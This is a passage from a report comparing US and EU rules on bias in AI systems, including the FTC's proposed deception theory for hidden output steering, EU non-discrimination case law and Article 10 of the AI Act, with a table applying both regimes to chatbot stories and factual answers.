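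Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, expected the final version only shortly before the law takes effect and asked that companies get at least another year to comply.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC answered Trump's request on July 1, 2026, more than three months late, with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for truthful and accurate output, so a company that secretly steers the system towards some other goal is likely to mislead them, which federal law forbids. It applies this reasoning even when the company is trying to comply with a state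 law, citing Colorado's revised act as its example. It argues that federal law overrides such an act to the extent that the two conflict.

The proposal has important limits. A company may be able to avoid deception by describing its model's aims truthfully. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the FTC also accepts that users can ask for inaccurate output, for example in creative work. The proposal also separates deliberate steering from errors caused by imperfect technology. Sayyed (2026), whose comments are otherwise critical, wants the FTC to keep and expand this distinction.

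Comments closed on July 31, and no final statement appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Supporters of the federal approach think people are entitled to answers without a hidden agenda. The America First Policy Institute accepts rules on child safety and transparency but rejects what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". FDD's comments to the FTC, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), treat the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with a biased writing assistant showed that users often can't detect steering. That assistant steered students towards stereotypes, but the argument for disclosure applies whichever way a developer steers.

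Critics reply that the FTC has misunderstood both accuracy and its own powers. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Leino and colleagues' results partly support that objection, since only some of their corrections made a classifier less accurate. EPIC (2026) argues that obeying a state law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override one. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government acting as "the arbiter of truth".

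Sayyed's objection about disclosure seems the most damaging to the FTC's claim that federal law overrides state law. If explaining a correction is enough to avoid deceiving anyone, a company can make the correction a state requires, disclose it, and comply with both laws, leaving no conflict for federal law to resolve.

The FTC's theory also depends on a system having some undistorted output that steering changes. When a question concerns a documented fact, the correct answer can serve as that output. When a model is asked to invent an engineer, the nearest equivalent would be the base model's output, which already reflects the choice of training text, the prompt and the decoding settings.

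### Equality law in Europe

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) distinguish *formal equality*, which means applying the same rules to everyone, from *substantive equality*, which means reducing the disadvantages that some groups face. They interpret European Union non-discrimination law as aiming at substantive equality. They argue that a measure that accepts past outcomes as its standard fits poorly with that aim, because it treats the existing situation as a neutral starting point.

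Under EU law, *indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a firm used to hire 20% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants, a model that copies those decisions perfectly would pass a bias-preserving measure such as equalized odds but still select women at half the rate of men. A court could treat that gap as initial evidence of discrimination and require the firm to justify it. Showing that the model accurately copies past decisions would not justify the gap.

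Wachter and colleagues therefore claim that a firm that relies on a bias-preserving measure when making decisions about people may have to justify the result, not that such measures are illegal.

An insurance case supports their view that accuracy is not always a defence. EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed a difference in risk. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in *Test-Achats*, so even correct statistics could not justify different premiums. The ruling concerned openly different treatment of men and women, so it does not settle how courts should treat a neutral-looking model.

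Other case law supports the critics. In *Kalanke* (1995), the same court rejected a German rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. EU law therefore limits how far an employer may go to equalise outcomes, and a model that automatically enforced equal hiring rates could face a legal challenge. A gap may also be justified, for example by a qualification that the job really requires. Equal outcomes can even harm the group they were meant to help, as in Wachter and colleagues' own example of the lender that ignores income.

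### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone brings a discrimination case. Its strictest data rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

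The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people the system will be used on. This requirement is closer to choosing a reference distribution than anything in the US orders, and the reference is a present population rather than the text or records a developer already has. A hiring model trained only on decisions from the 1980s would be hard to defend under this rule, even if it reproduced those decisions accurately.

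Article 10 emphasizes data in which a system's output affects its later input, and Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit such feedback loops. Developers may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and when other data would not be enough. Like the US guidance, the Act sets no fairness metric or threshold.

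Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have lighter duties. They must document their training data and any methods they used to detect identifiable biases in it, and publish a summary of the data. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original date can be relied on only if that proposal did not become law. The Commission also proposed letting developers of systems outside the high-risk category use sensitive data to correct bias.

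The argument for rules on data is that they make developers look for a problem before the system has rejected anyone, while leaving the choice of measure to people who know how the system will be used. One technical objection is that correcting the data doesn't reliably correct the output, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues found with balanced photographs. A developer could comply with Article 10 and still sell a model that exaggerates a bias, unless it also tests the model's output.

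### A story and a statistic

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a story about an engineer, and another asks what share of American engineers are women. Only the second request has a correct answer, which is about 15% according to the labour statistics used for the persona audit. The table applies the two approaches to possible outputs. Its entries are interpretations of the texts, not court rulings.

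| Output | US federal approach | European approach |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every story is about a man because the model picks the likeliest gender | No clear objection, since nobody intended it | No rule on the share |
| Half the stories are about women because of a hidden instruction | Possible breach of neutrality, and possible deception under the FTC's proposal | No rule on the share |
| Half the stories are about women because of a disclosed setting | Probably acceptable | No rule on the share |
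| The factual answer is "about 15%" | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The factual answer is "half" because the developer tuned it that way | Clear breach of truth-seeking, and deception under the proposal if undisclosed | No general duty of truthfulness in these laws |
| The factual answer is "half" by mistake | Untruthful, but outside the FTC's main target | No general duty of truthfulness in these laws |

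Under the US approach, a deliberate correction in the stories would get closer scrutiny than an accidental exaggeration, even if the exaggeration left the output further from the actual makeup of the workforce. The truth-seeking principle doesn't apply to the stories, because it covers requests for facts and analysis. The FTC's allowance for creative work may also protect the hidden instruction that makes the correction, although a user who asks for a story hasn't necessarily asked for a particular mix of characters.

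European equality law mostly concerns the treatment of real people, rather than fictional characters, in areas such as employment and services. The AI Act doesn't normally class a story-writing chatbot as high-risk. Neither sets a target that a publisher could use for the share of women characters in a collection of generated stories.

The approaches conflict much more when a model ranks real applicants for an engineering job. In the EU, the employer may have to justify a gap between men and women, so the developer has a reason to reduce it. Discrimination law also applies to American employers, but the Justice Department considers it unconstitutional for a state to make AI companies prevent unintended gaps, and the FTC could treat an undisclosed adjustment as deception. A developer selling in both markets could still make the adjustment and disclose it to customers.
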